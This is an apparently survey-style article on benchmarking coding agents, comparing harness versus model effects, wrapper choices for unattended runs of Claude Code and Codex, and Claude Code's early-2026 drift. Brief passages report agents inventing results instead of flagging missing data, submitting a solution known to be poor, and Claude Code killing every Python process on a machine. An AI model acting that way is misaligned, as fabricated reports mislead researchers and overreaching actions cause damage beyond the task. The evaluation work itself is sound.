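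The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared. Zhang and colleagues chose models for their similarity, which keeps MV low, and designed harnesses to differ, which raises HV. They acknowledge that HV depends on the range of harnesses and do not claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. Leaving out the minimal harness, the weakest design, lowers the ratio to about 3.3, so that harness explains much but not all of the result.

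They also count six reversals in the ranking of two models, out of nine possible. Three of these involve a gap of half a percentage point, or one attempt out of 200. The two runs in each cell never differed by more than one point. Bjarnason and colleagues found much larger differences between identical runs on five times as many tasks.

Zhang and colleagues say an experiment would refute their claim if it varied both models and harnesses on long tasks, used models of comparable ability, and found a higher average MV than HV.

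### SWE-Bench Pro V2 and the refutation test

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI and Reflection AI ran an experiment of this kind while repairing the benchmark. After an audit, they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. In one task, the hidden test required the app name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any agent they tried before the repair. Scores on the old version, including all four for Opus 4.5, therefore include failures that no agent could reasonably have avoided, and they are not comparable with scores on the new version.

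Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three open-source harnesses on all 642 tasks in the repaired set. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, has a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each model had a context window of a million tokens, 50 minutes per task, and network access only to its own endpoint.

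| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

Only GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had gaps of under two points between harnesses. Of their six paired comparisons, only Kimi K3 in OpenCode versus Pi was significant (p = 0.03), and it would not be after correcting for the number of tests. Inkling's weakness in Pi is much clearer, since it solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and only 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode.

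Zhang and colleagues' measure gives an average MV of 16.8 and an average HV of 3.7 on this grid. The choice of model mattered about 4.6 times as much as the choice of harness, the outcome they said would refute their claim. They could reply that Inkling is not a comparable model, since it scored about 5 to 12 points below the other two. Without Inkling, MV falls to 0.5 and HV to 0.4. Both values are within the error of single runs, so neither factor clearly dominates for the other two models.

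Dan and colleagues' analysis of individual successes and failures is consistent with this. Differences between tasks explain 32% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences between harnesses. On the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3's score still varied by only one task between harnesses, but Kimi K3's ranged from 41 to 45 and Inkling's from 21 to 32. Each model also attempted each task only once per harness, and no harness was a model vendor's own product.

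### Production harnesses compared with reruns

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code (a commercial CLI), mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model unchanged in at least one harness. All seven models attempted the 45 tasks that human annotators had judged to need more than an hour. Four also attempted the other 447.

Two runs of the same agent on the 45 hard tasks typically disagreed on 13% of them. Two runs of the same model in different harnesses also disagreed on 13%, so changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the agent. Two different models in the same harness disagreed on 26%.

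No harness led consistently. Across the four models on the larger set, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Results for single models are less certain, because one run over 445 scorable tasks cannot reliably detect differences smaller than 5 points, and eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within that range.

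Claude Opus 5.5 is the most relevant model for Claude Code baselines, because Claude Code could call it without the compatibility layer that other vendors' models required. Of the 45 hard tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 of the other tasks, Claude Code led by about two points, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

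A harness effect can appear by chance in a single round of runs. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first attempted the larger set, its scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second attempt, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, with a corrected p-value of 0.024. A study with only the second attempt would have reported a significant difference, but over both attempts the difference is 1.8 points and not significant.

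Some pairings of model and harness did show real effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses on the larger set. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit helped, though not by a statistically significant amount. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A researcher who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode in general.

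The models in this study range from about 70% to 95% on the larger set, which is too wide for Zhang and colleagues' test, since it needs comparable models. The results do suggest, though, that Zhang and colleagues' limits of 50 steps and 4,096 output tokens per response may have held back all three of their models. GPT-5.4 reached only 63.5% in their full harness, on a sample with a similar mix of difficulty to the full set. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model that Liu and Han ran on their own hardware using mini-SWE-agent, solved about 67% of all the tasks. A harness can improve results more when such limits are tight.

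HarnessTax, a study from the Sky Lab at Berkeley, tested 21 pairings of a model with a harness (Claude Code, Codex CLI or Pi). *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) summarises the results: the harness barely affected the success rate but changed the cost by up to five times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of the tasks in all three harnesses, but Claude Code cost twice as much as Pi, partly because its first request contained ten times as much text. Because 97% is close to the maximum score, the study provides little evidence about harder tasks.

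Cost depended on the pairing of model and harness in Liu and Han's runs too. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3 to 4 times as much as OpenCode, the cheapest harness. With Opus 5.5, the three harnesses' costs were within 10% of each other on the hard tasks.

### When the choice of harness matters

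The largest effects come from a specific mismatch between a model and its harness. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), unrelated to the Berkeley study, reports an extreme case outside coding. Qwen3.8 Flash Next operated a desktop computer through two interfaces that differed only in the format they required for its actions. Its mean score on 55 selected tasks was 81.64 with one interface and 28.90 with the other. In one failed task, the model kept writing a screen coordinate as a list when the interface required a plain number, so none of its clicks worked.

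An outside researcher can create a mismatch like this without noticing. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. When a commercial product scores surprisingly low as a baseline, researchers should rule out a faulty adapter before drawing conclusions about the product.

A small context window also makes the harness more important. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and compared a full conversation history with one that shortened older tool results as the window filled. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the shorter history raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, the two histories gave similar results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found the same pattern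 across four models and attributed most of the benefit to preventing failures from window overflow. Dan and colleagues used million-token windows, which almost entirely removed this source of difference.

Stronger models seem to depend less on their harness. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* reports that ready-made tools help models with weak command-line skills, while models with good skills do as well with the command line alone, at lower cost. This fits OpenAI's gap, which fell from 25 points for GPT-5 to 4 for GPT-5.4, and Inkling's greater sensitivity on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

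The payments company Ramp tested each of 13 models in its vendor's harness and in a generic one. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) plots the points each model lost in the generic harness against its score on a general index of ability. Opus 5.5 gained 3.4 points in the generic harness and Fable 5.2 lost 0.4, whereas GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, lost 9.8. Weaker models tended to lose more, but the trend has a p-value of 0.051, and ability explains only 30% of the variation. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points, while Muse Wonder, with almost the same ability score, lost 0.8.

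Zhang and colleagues rejected the idea that better models would make harnesses unimportant, pointing out that Anthropic had redesigned Claude Code's components as its models improved instead of removing them. The newer results are some evidence against their view, but they are not conclusive. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a fuller harness still beat mini-SWE-agent by 7.4 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 6.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, neither of which is a weak model.

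Models don't reliably do better in their vendor's own harness either. Training can give one harness an advantage, and Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another. GPT models have repeatedly done worse outside Codex CLI, but Anthropic's recent models show little sign of needing Claude Code.

The effect of the harness also depends on the type of task. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared vendor harnesses with a neutral one on private tasks. With Opus 4.8, the results differed by only 1.25 points overall, but by 9.0 points on repository tasks and by 23.7 points in the opposite direction on contest problems. A different mix of the two task types could have favoured either harness.

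### Beating a product that runs another model

When a research system beats a commercial agent that runs a different model, the researchers can claim that one combination of model and harness beat another under the stated settings and at the stated cost. They can't yet credit their harness, because the model alone may explain the lead, as in the Notebook example. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses and two models on 50 tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses and 4 to 10 points from a model upgrade.

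The Notebook group's remedy, running the product again with the group's own model, splits such a lead into two parts. Call the research system's model and harness M1 and H1, and the product's M2 and H2. Then:

B(M1, H1) − B(M2, H2) = [B(M1, H1) − B(M1, H2)] + [B(M1, H2) − B(M2, H2)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the harness while keeping the research system's model. The second is the effect of changing the model inside the product. The researchers already have two of the scores and need only B(M1, H2), the score of the product running their model.

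Dan and colleagues' results show why this run matters. Suppose Pi were the research harness, running Kimi K3, and OpenCode the product, running Inkling. Pi would lead by 4.4 points, 96.0% to 91.6%. But Kimi K3 scores 97.7% in OpenCode, so using Pi instead of OpenCode lowered the score by 1.7 points, while using Kimi K3 instead of Inkling raised it by 6.1. With Inkling in both harnesses, Pi trails OpenCode by 7.5 points.

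A win with a weaker model is better evidence for the research harness. If M1 scores below M2 inside the product, the second bracket is negative, so the harness effect must be larger than the lead. The researchers still have to show that M1 is weaker in that product, because a ranking from another harness may not hold there, as happened with the GPT-5.4 models. If the product does not support M1, they can run M2 in their own harness and measure the harness effect with that model.

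Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun of the same agent beside every difference between harnesses, so readers can see whether switching harnesses changed the results more than rerunning the old one would have.

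## Claude Code and Codex inside researchers' own test setups

A coding CLI normally relies on a user to approve commands, answer questions and decide when the work is finished. Researchers who use one as a baseline usually have to run it without that user, inside test software built for other agents. To do this, they write a wrapper, a program that starts the CLI, gives it the task, applies the limits and collects the answer. Teams that ran Claude Code and Codex this way got very different results, partly because of the wrapper.

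### METR's time-horizon comparison

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, runs most of its tests in two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Sceptics asked whether Claude Code and Codex would do much better than these harnesses, since so much work has gone into making them good at software engineering. In February 2026 METR tested both products on its own tasks.

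METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however long the agent itself needs. For the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), people and agents attempted 170 tasks, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. The curve can be written as:

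chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, it has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. A better harness could lengthen the horizon of the same model.

ReAct is the simplest of the four harnesses in the comparison, with only a basic loop of action and result. Before every action, Triframe has an adviser suggest a strategy, several parallel subagents propose actions, and several more rate the proposals, then carries out only the highest-rated one. Codex uses a simple loop like ReAct's, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Codex and Claude Code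 both give the model much longer instructions than METR's harnesses do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each vendor has also optimised its product for its own models, whereas METR had not optimised ReAct or Triframe for any model family.

METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and for GPT-5 in Triframe. It added Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, so the model stayed the same within each comparison. The limit per run was 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, regardless of harness. Preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each product with whichever of its own two harnesses seemed stronger for that model.

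METR used the bootstrap to check whether the differences exceeded chance. This method draws many random samples from the existing results and repeats the comparison on each one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, almost an even split, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant at the usual 5 percent level, which would require one side to lead in about 97.5% of samples.

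METR could still have missed a moderate advantage for one side, because time horizon estimates are imprecise. For another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Using the same tasks for both harnesses can remove only part of that uncertainty. METR suitably concludes only that the products do not make a huge difference for these two models. It had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials of the products with other models, and it expected to repeat the comparison as new models came out.

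The Codex result does not necessarily contradict the Center for AI Safety's finding that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in Codex CLI than in a plain shell harness. The two comparisons used different tasks and different baseline harnesses. Codex could be much better than a plain harness and still be no better than an elaborate one like Triframe.

### What METR changed to run the products

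METR made two changes to existing wrappers for Claude Code and Codex. It added messages that told the agent how much of its token budget was left, and it retried model requests that had timed out. METR left out the budget messages for one of the 69 task families in HCAST, a set of tasks within its suite, because of a scoring problem.

After the runs, METR checked for technical faults by reading the transcripts of tasks on which a product had done far worse than METR's own harness. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR re-scored those runs. METR also used a language model to scan every run for cheating and reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

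The search for faults focused on the products' failures, so it was more likely to raise their scores than to lower them. The finding that they still did not lead is therefore more convincing.

### Whether an unattended test is fair

GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report to a user who was not there, including offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR took this as a sign that the model had not recognised that it was in an automated test. METR also suspected that the lack of replies might put the model in a situation unlike those in its training. A user could accept such an offer in normal use, but in an unattended run any work the agent leaves for approval stays undone.

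Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had other problems. In one run it made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Another task limited how many times the agent could query a function. In several runs, the agent used most of its queries in an automated script that did not print the results, so it learned nothing from them. A user watching these runs might have stepped in.

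METR was not surprised that the products failed to win easily, because people mostly use them interactively and its tasks allow no human input. It considered its wrappers rough and thought small changes, such as instructions not to give up early, might improve the results moderately, but it did not test this.

Whether the test was fair depends on the claim it supports. METR wants to know what agents can do alone, and an unattended run is the right test of that, even if the product was designed for something else. The result is weak evidence of how well an agent works with programmers who supervise it, which is what a company planning to use it that way needs to know.

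Too few tokens may also have held the agents back. METR plotted each agent's results against token use, counting any run still unfinished at a given point as a failure. If the curve levels off before the limit, extra tokens are unlikely to help. Claude Code's curve had not clearly levelled off, so METR reran the agent with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, and METR concluded that the budget was probably not a large factor.

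METR ran Codex with plain GPT-5 to keep the comparison with Triframe direct, although OpenAI also offered GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model meant for Codex. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a much smaller gain would matter to a researcher who wanted Codex as a strong baseline.

### ResearchGym's attempt at neutral conditions

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on machine-learning research. For each of five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, it gave the agent the data, the grading program and the existing methods, but withheld the paper's new method. The agent had to invent and test its own. A score of 1 means the agent's method did as well as the paper's.

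The researchers argue that comparing harnesses only makes sense under identical settings, including web access, budgets and prompts, and they worked hard to find neutral conditions. According to Appendix D.3, both products had one attempt at each task, with a limit of $20 and 24 hours. All agents also used the same type of processor and a prepared software environment for each task.

Other conditions still differed. The team's own harness, RG-Agent, ran GPT-5 three times on each task, with a budget of $10 and 12 hours per run. Its search tool could exclude pages published after a chosen date, whereas Claude Code could only block listed addresses. The researchers had also used three practice tasks to adjust RG-Agent's prompts, tools and handling of long conversations. The smaller budget probably did little to worsen RG-Agent's results, because they did not improve when the researchers continued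 its best run on each task for another 12 hours and $10.

| Task | Claude Code with Opus 4.5, one run | Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, one run | RG-Agent with GPT-5, average of three runs | RG-Agent with GPT-5, best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.403 | 0.943 |
| Materials tokenisation | No valid result | 0.490 | 0.165 | 0.494 |
| Cross-modal retrieval | No valid result | 0.966 | 0.626 | 0.963 |
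| Time-series explanation | No valid result | 0.171 | 0.635 | 1.072 |
| Replay buffers | 0.217 | 0.497 | 0.141 | 0.343 |
| Average | 0.240 | 0.621 | 0.394 | 0.763 |

Codex has a much higher average than Claude Code, but most of that difference comes from missing results, which count as zero. Claude Code reported scores on cross-modal retrieval, but the researchers rejected them because it had combined the best figures from two incompatible configurations. A valid score equal to Codex's on that task alone would have raised Claude Code's average from 0.240 to 0.434.

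One run of each product is also not enough to establish which is better, because results on these tasks vary widely between runs. In continual learning, RG-Agent's three runs reached about 0.93, 0.21 and 0.04 of the accuracy of the strongest method the agent had been given.

Codex's single run beats RG-Agent's average but not its best of three, and the average is the fairer comparison for a single run. Each agent used a different model, so the table cannot show what any harness contributed. Both products came close to a published method on at least one task, but Claude Code often failed to deliver a valid result.

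### A 31-point gap in social science

In June 2026, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues reported a much clearer difference in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. They gave the agents the data and code behind 54 published papers, with identifying details removed. The agents had to run each analysis and answer a total of 221 questions about the results. Averaged over three runs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% correctly and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1%. Claude Code's runs ranged from 92.6% to 94.5% and Codex's from 58.4% to 65.3%, so run-to-run variation cannot explain the gap.

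The two agents differed in model, harness, permission settings and prompt. The researchers first gave Codex the same prompt as Claude Code, and it scored only 47.2%. It often failed to repair old code that needed a missing package or pointed to a folder on the original author's computer. They then wrote a longer prompt for Codex that listed common faults and told it to write a new script that avoided them. The table shows how the gap changed with the prompt and materials while each agent's model and harness stayed the same.

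| Condition | Claude Code | Codex | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's prompt for both | 93.4% | 47.2% | 46.2 points |
| Longer prompt for Codex | 93.4% | 62.1% | 31.3 points |
| As above, with the published paper added | 94.5% | 65.4% | 29.1 points |
| Paper added, with an instruction to favour results that match it | 94.1% | 74.1% | 20.0 points |

The last row is not a fair measure of ability, because the agents could see the published results and had a reason to copy them. On the ten tasks that had no answer because data was missing, Codex's accuracy fell to 60% and Claude Code's to 70%, because both invented results instead of reporting the problem.

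The row still helps explain why Codex failed. With its longer prompt alone, Codex produced no answer on 17.8% of tasks. Adding the paper cut this to 12.2%, and adding the instruction cut it to 0.5%. Some of the improvement may come from copying, but Codex also seems to have stopped working on tasks it would have continued with under a different prompt.

Codex's accuracy rises from 62.1% to 75.5% when the tasks it left unanswered are excluded. Roughly 13 points of the original gap therefore come from unanswered tasks and 18 from wrong answers. A better prompt or wrapper might recover much of the 13 points. The wrong answers are harder to attribute to the set-up, although a different prompt could affect them too.

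The permission settings may also have hurt Codex. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, an earlier version of the study by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, includes both configurations. Claude Code could run any shell command without asking, apart from a few web tools. Codex ran under an approval policy called "untrusted", which normally requires the user's approval for anything outside a short list of safe commands, but no user was present to give it. Codex also could not write to the computer's usual temporary folders, which package installers often need. Missing R packages were among its common failures, but the results do not show how many of these failures the settings caused.

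Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how well the agents debug and carry out an analysis, though they say they cannot formally separate the factors. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did this job much better than Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex under those prompts and permissions. To attribute the gap to the harness, the researchers would have to run one model in both products with equivalent permissions.

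### The same products on a related job

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested the same two pairings on another social-science task and found no such gap. Their agents received the data from 48 papers and a description of the methods, but not the original code, and had to write the analysis in Python. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced the published numbers about equally well.

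The difference between the two tasks could explain this. Codex had struggled to repair somebody else's program, and an agent that writes its own does not have to do that. The studies also used different permissions and prompts. Given these differences, the 31-point gap is poor evidence that Claude Code is better at social-science analysis in general.

Kohler and colleagues also ran one model, GPT-5.4, in three harnesses. They checked how often the agent's coefficients, which describe the effect of one variable on another, had the same sign as the published ones. The signs matched 91% of the time in OpenCode and 78% in mini-SWE-agent, with Codex CLI in between. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68% of the time.

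OpenCode outperformed the other set-ups, but it made more than twice as many tool calls, used many more tokens and took longer. The researchers attribute at least part of its success to this extra work. Codex might have closed some of the gap if it had been told to check its results more thoroughly, so the comparison does not show which harness is better given equal resources. Small differences in this study also call for caution, because when the researchers reran Claude Code and Codex on 20 papers, about half of the coefficients differed significantly between two runs of the same agent.

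### Choices in the wrapper

Researchers first have to decide which commands an agent may run. If the wrapper blocks too many, the agent fails at tasks it could have done, as may have happened to Codex. Approving every command risks damage. In one ResearchGym run, Claude Code found duplicate processes and tried to clean up by ending every Python program on the machine, including itself. Giving each run its own container, a sealed-off software environment, lets researchers approve all commands for every agent while limiting the damage.

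An agent may still be able to reach the web when its search tool is turned off. Alizadeh and colleagues disabled Codex's web search but left its network connection open, because reproducing an old analysis often requires downloading packages. Kohler and colleagues prohibited agents from fetching the original paper or code. They scanned the logs for forbidden addresses and files, inspected suspicious runs by hand and reran any in which information had leaked. The same kind of audit can be used with all harnesses, even if their blocking features differ.

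Limits on time, tokens and money are not interchangeable, and some are hard to enforce on commercial products. Garikaparthi and colleagues could track RG-Agent's spending after every message, but Claude Code and Codex reported costs only at the end of a turn, when they may already have exceeded the limit. METR's method of plotting results against token use helps because it shows, from existing logs, how each agent would have scored with a smaller budget.

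Claude Code and Codex also did not always recover well when long runs were interrupted. After repeated connection failures, Codex sometimes started a new conversation with no record of its earlier work and did not report an error. The ResearchGym team wrote code to detect this and return to the original session. Claude Code's resume function was unreliable, so the team pasted the old transcript into a new session, cutting it to 140,000 characters if necessary. RG-Agent got its full conversation back, a difference that could affect scores on a 24-hour task.

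A wrapper also needs a rule for when the agent has finished. Coding CLIs usually return control to the user when the model replies without calling a tool, so a question to the user can end an unattended run. RG-Agent had to call a special tool to finish, and its instructions were to keep working until time ran out. The team had also prepared an automatic message telling it to continue and use its best judgement. A product that stops at its first reply without a tool call is at a disadvantage against an agent with this support.

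Researchers can give the product the same instructions and automatic replies, but each addition makes it less like the version people install. Reporting the score with and without the additions solves most of this problem. Alizadeh and colleagues did this for Codex's two prompts, so readers can use whichever figure fits their question.

Finally, the researcher has to choose between a subscription and the API, the paid interface that programs use to send requests to a model. A subscription is closer to the way many people use these products, but the researcher may not be able to see what a run costs. Kohler and colleagues ran Codex through a subscription and got no cost figures, so they could not compare its cost with OpenCode's. API access makes it easier to count tokens and costs, but heavy use hits rate limits. ResearchGym let Codex retry a failed request up to 30 times, with waits of up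 to an hour, and did not count the waiting time against the agent.

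## Claude Code's changes in early 2026 and attempts to detect drift from outside

Researchers write the wrapper, but the vendor controls the product inside it. That product can drift, meaning that its behaviour changes over time under the same name. Many Claude Code users suspected drift in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's postmortem of April 23, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company had reversed or repaired all three by April 20.

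### Three changes in seven weeks

When Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in February, the default reasoning effort was high. For some users, the model thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, medium effort had shortened the wait considerably but produced slightly less intelligent work. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less capable. Anthropic added startup notices and a menu for changing the effort, but most people kept the default. Anthropic changed the default back to high on April 7.

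The second change, which Anthropic released on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has access to its reasons for previous edits. When a user returns to a session after a long break, the server has dropped the conversation from its cache and must process it all again. The change was meant to make this cheaper and faster by deleting old reasoning once, when a session resumed after more than an hour of inactivity.

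Because of a programming error, Claude Code repeated the deletion on every later turn, so each request kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was deleted. As the model lost more of the record of its decisions, users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, in version 2.1.101.

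The third change concerned the system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness sends to the model. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic released it on April 16 with an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a wider set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20, in version 2.1.116.

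| Change | In force | Models | How an experimenter could avoid it | Would a short, fresh session show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Set the effort explicitly | Yes |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Pin a release from before March 26 | No |
| Length limits | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Pin a release from before April 16 | Yes, but the effect was small |

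By these dates, at least one of the changes was in force on all but about six days between March 4 and April 20.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

Anthropic knew that medium effort had a cost and misjudged how much users would mind. The other two problems got past its tests.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the deletion bug. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran on Anthropic's servers for internal users only. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Many command-line runs in those two weeks may therefore have avoided the bug even after a long pause. Engineers took over a week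 to find the cause.

Anthropic tested the length limits internally for several weeks and saw no sign of harm, but its pre-release evaluations did not include the one that later showed the drop.

Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback.

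Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build, and it plans to test every system prompt change on each model separately. It will also introduce risky changes gradually, which should expose faults earlier but may mean that two research groups running Claude Code on the same day get different behaviour.

### What pinning and explicit settings can prevent

An experimenter who set the effort to high would have avoided the lower default. One who relied on the default would have trouble working out later which level the agent had used, because it depended on the type of account as well as the date. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, a copy of the release notes from March 4, announces medium effort for Max and Team subscribers. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94*, the default returned to high effort on April 7 for Team and Enterprise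 customers, people who paid through an API key and people who used a cloud reseller. The notes do not mention the Pro and Max plans, which appear only in an Anthropic weekly digest covering the week after April 17, although the postmortem gives April 7 for the whole reversal.

A researcher with a Max subscription may therefore have run Opus 4.6 at medium effort for about two weeks longer than the postmortem implies. Meanwhile, Opus 4.7 arrived with a new default, "xhigh", which Anthropic's (2026) digest for April 13 to 17 places between high and max. A paper that reports only "default settings" for runs in this seven-week period could mean any of three effort levels.

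Pinning a version keeps out later changes, but it also preserves any fault in the chosen release. A group that pinned Claude Code on April 1 would have kept the deletion bug for the rest of its study, while people who accepted updates got the fix on April 10. Recording the version at least lets readers check for known faults. Hu and colleagues, for example, used version 2.1.169, so their Claude Code runs came after all three repairs.

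Claude Code version 2.1.68, which lowered the default effort, also removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's own API. Anyone who had pinned either model was switched to Opus 4.6 automatically. A study that fixed the model name but let the software update could therefore have changed models halfway through.

Even a pinned release may not behave the same way every day, because some of its settings can depend on Anthropic's servers. For example, a user analysed nearly 120,000 requests and concluded that in early March, Claude Code had begun to cache text for five minutes instead of an hour. VentureBeat reports that an Anthropic engineer confirmed a deliberate change on March 6 but denied that it made the product worse. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, added that turning off telemetry, the usage data that the program sends back, also turns off "experiment gates", the switches that let a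 vendor test a behaviour on some users. Without them, Claude Code could fall back to the five-minute cache. Two researchers using the same release could therefore face different costs if one had disabled telemetry for privacy.

The deletion bug would hardly have shown up in a normal benchmark, because each task starts a new session and the agent works without a break, so the session never sits idle for an hour. The bug could have affected longer research tasks, in which an agent may wait hours for a training run or for a rate limit to reset, but Anthropic does not say whether such waiting counted as idle time.

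### Studies that used the API in the same weeks

The three changes affected Claude Code, the consumer product Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent software development kit (SDK). Anthropic found no fault in its API or in the systems that run its models.

Suppose two groups tested Opus 4.6 on April 1. One called the API from its own harness and requested high effort. The other ran Claude Code with its default settings, so it probably got medium effort, and any session resumed after a long pause could lose most of its earlier reasoning. If the first group reported that its harness beat Claude Code, part of its lead might come from the medium-effort default, which Anthropic reversed six days later.

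Paying for Claude Code through an API key would not have avoided this, because the requests still pass through Claude Code's harness. The April 7 release notes list API-key users among those who had been on medium effort.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, also wrote that the complaints had real causes, which lay in the harness and not in the models. Both accounts rest on Anthropic's own investigation. To check it, an outsider would have needed regular measurements from before the problems began.

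### Evidence from session logs and a mismatched benchmark

Some users tried to prove the decline with their own records. On April 2 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls. According to VentureBeat, Laurenzo estimated that the model had reasoned much less deeply since February. It also stopped early more often and was more likely to start editing before it had studied the code.

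Cherny disputed the main conclusion, saying that a February update had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Anyone who estimates reasoning from what Claude Code displays could mistake hidden reasoning for reduced reasoning. But Cherny also pointed to an early February change that affected the reasoning itself and that the postmortem leaves out. Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model adjust how much it reasons about each task instead of using a fixed budget (Fortune, 2026). This came weeks before the three changes in the postmortem, so those three may not explain everything that Laurenzo saw.

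Logs cover real work, including the long sessions that benchmarks leave out. But a project usually gets larger and harder over two months, so even an unchanged agent will fail more often.

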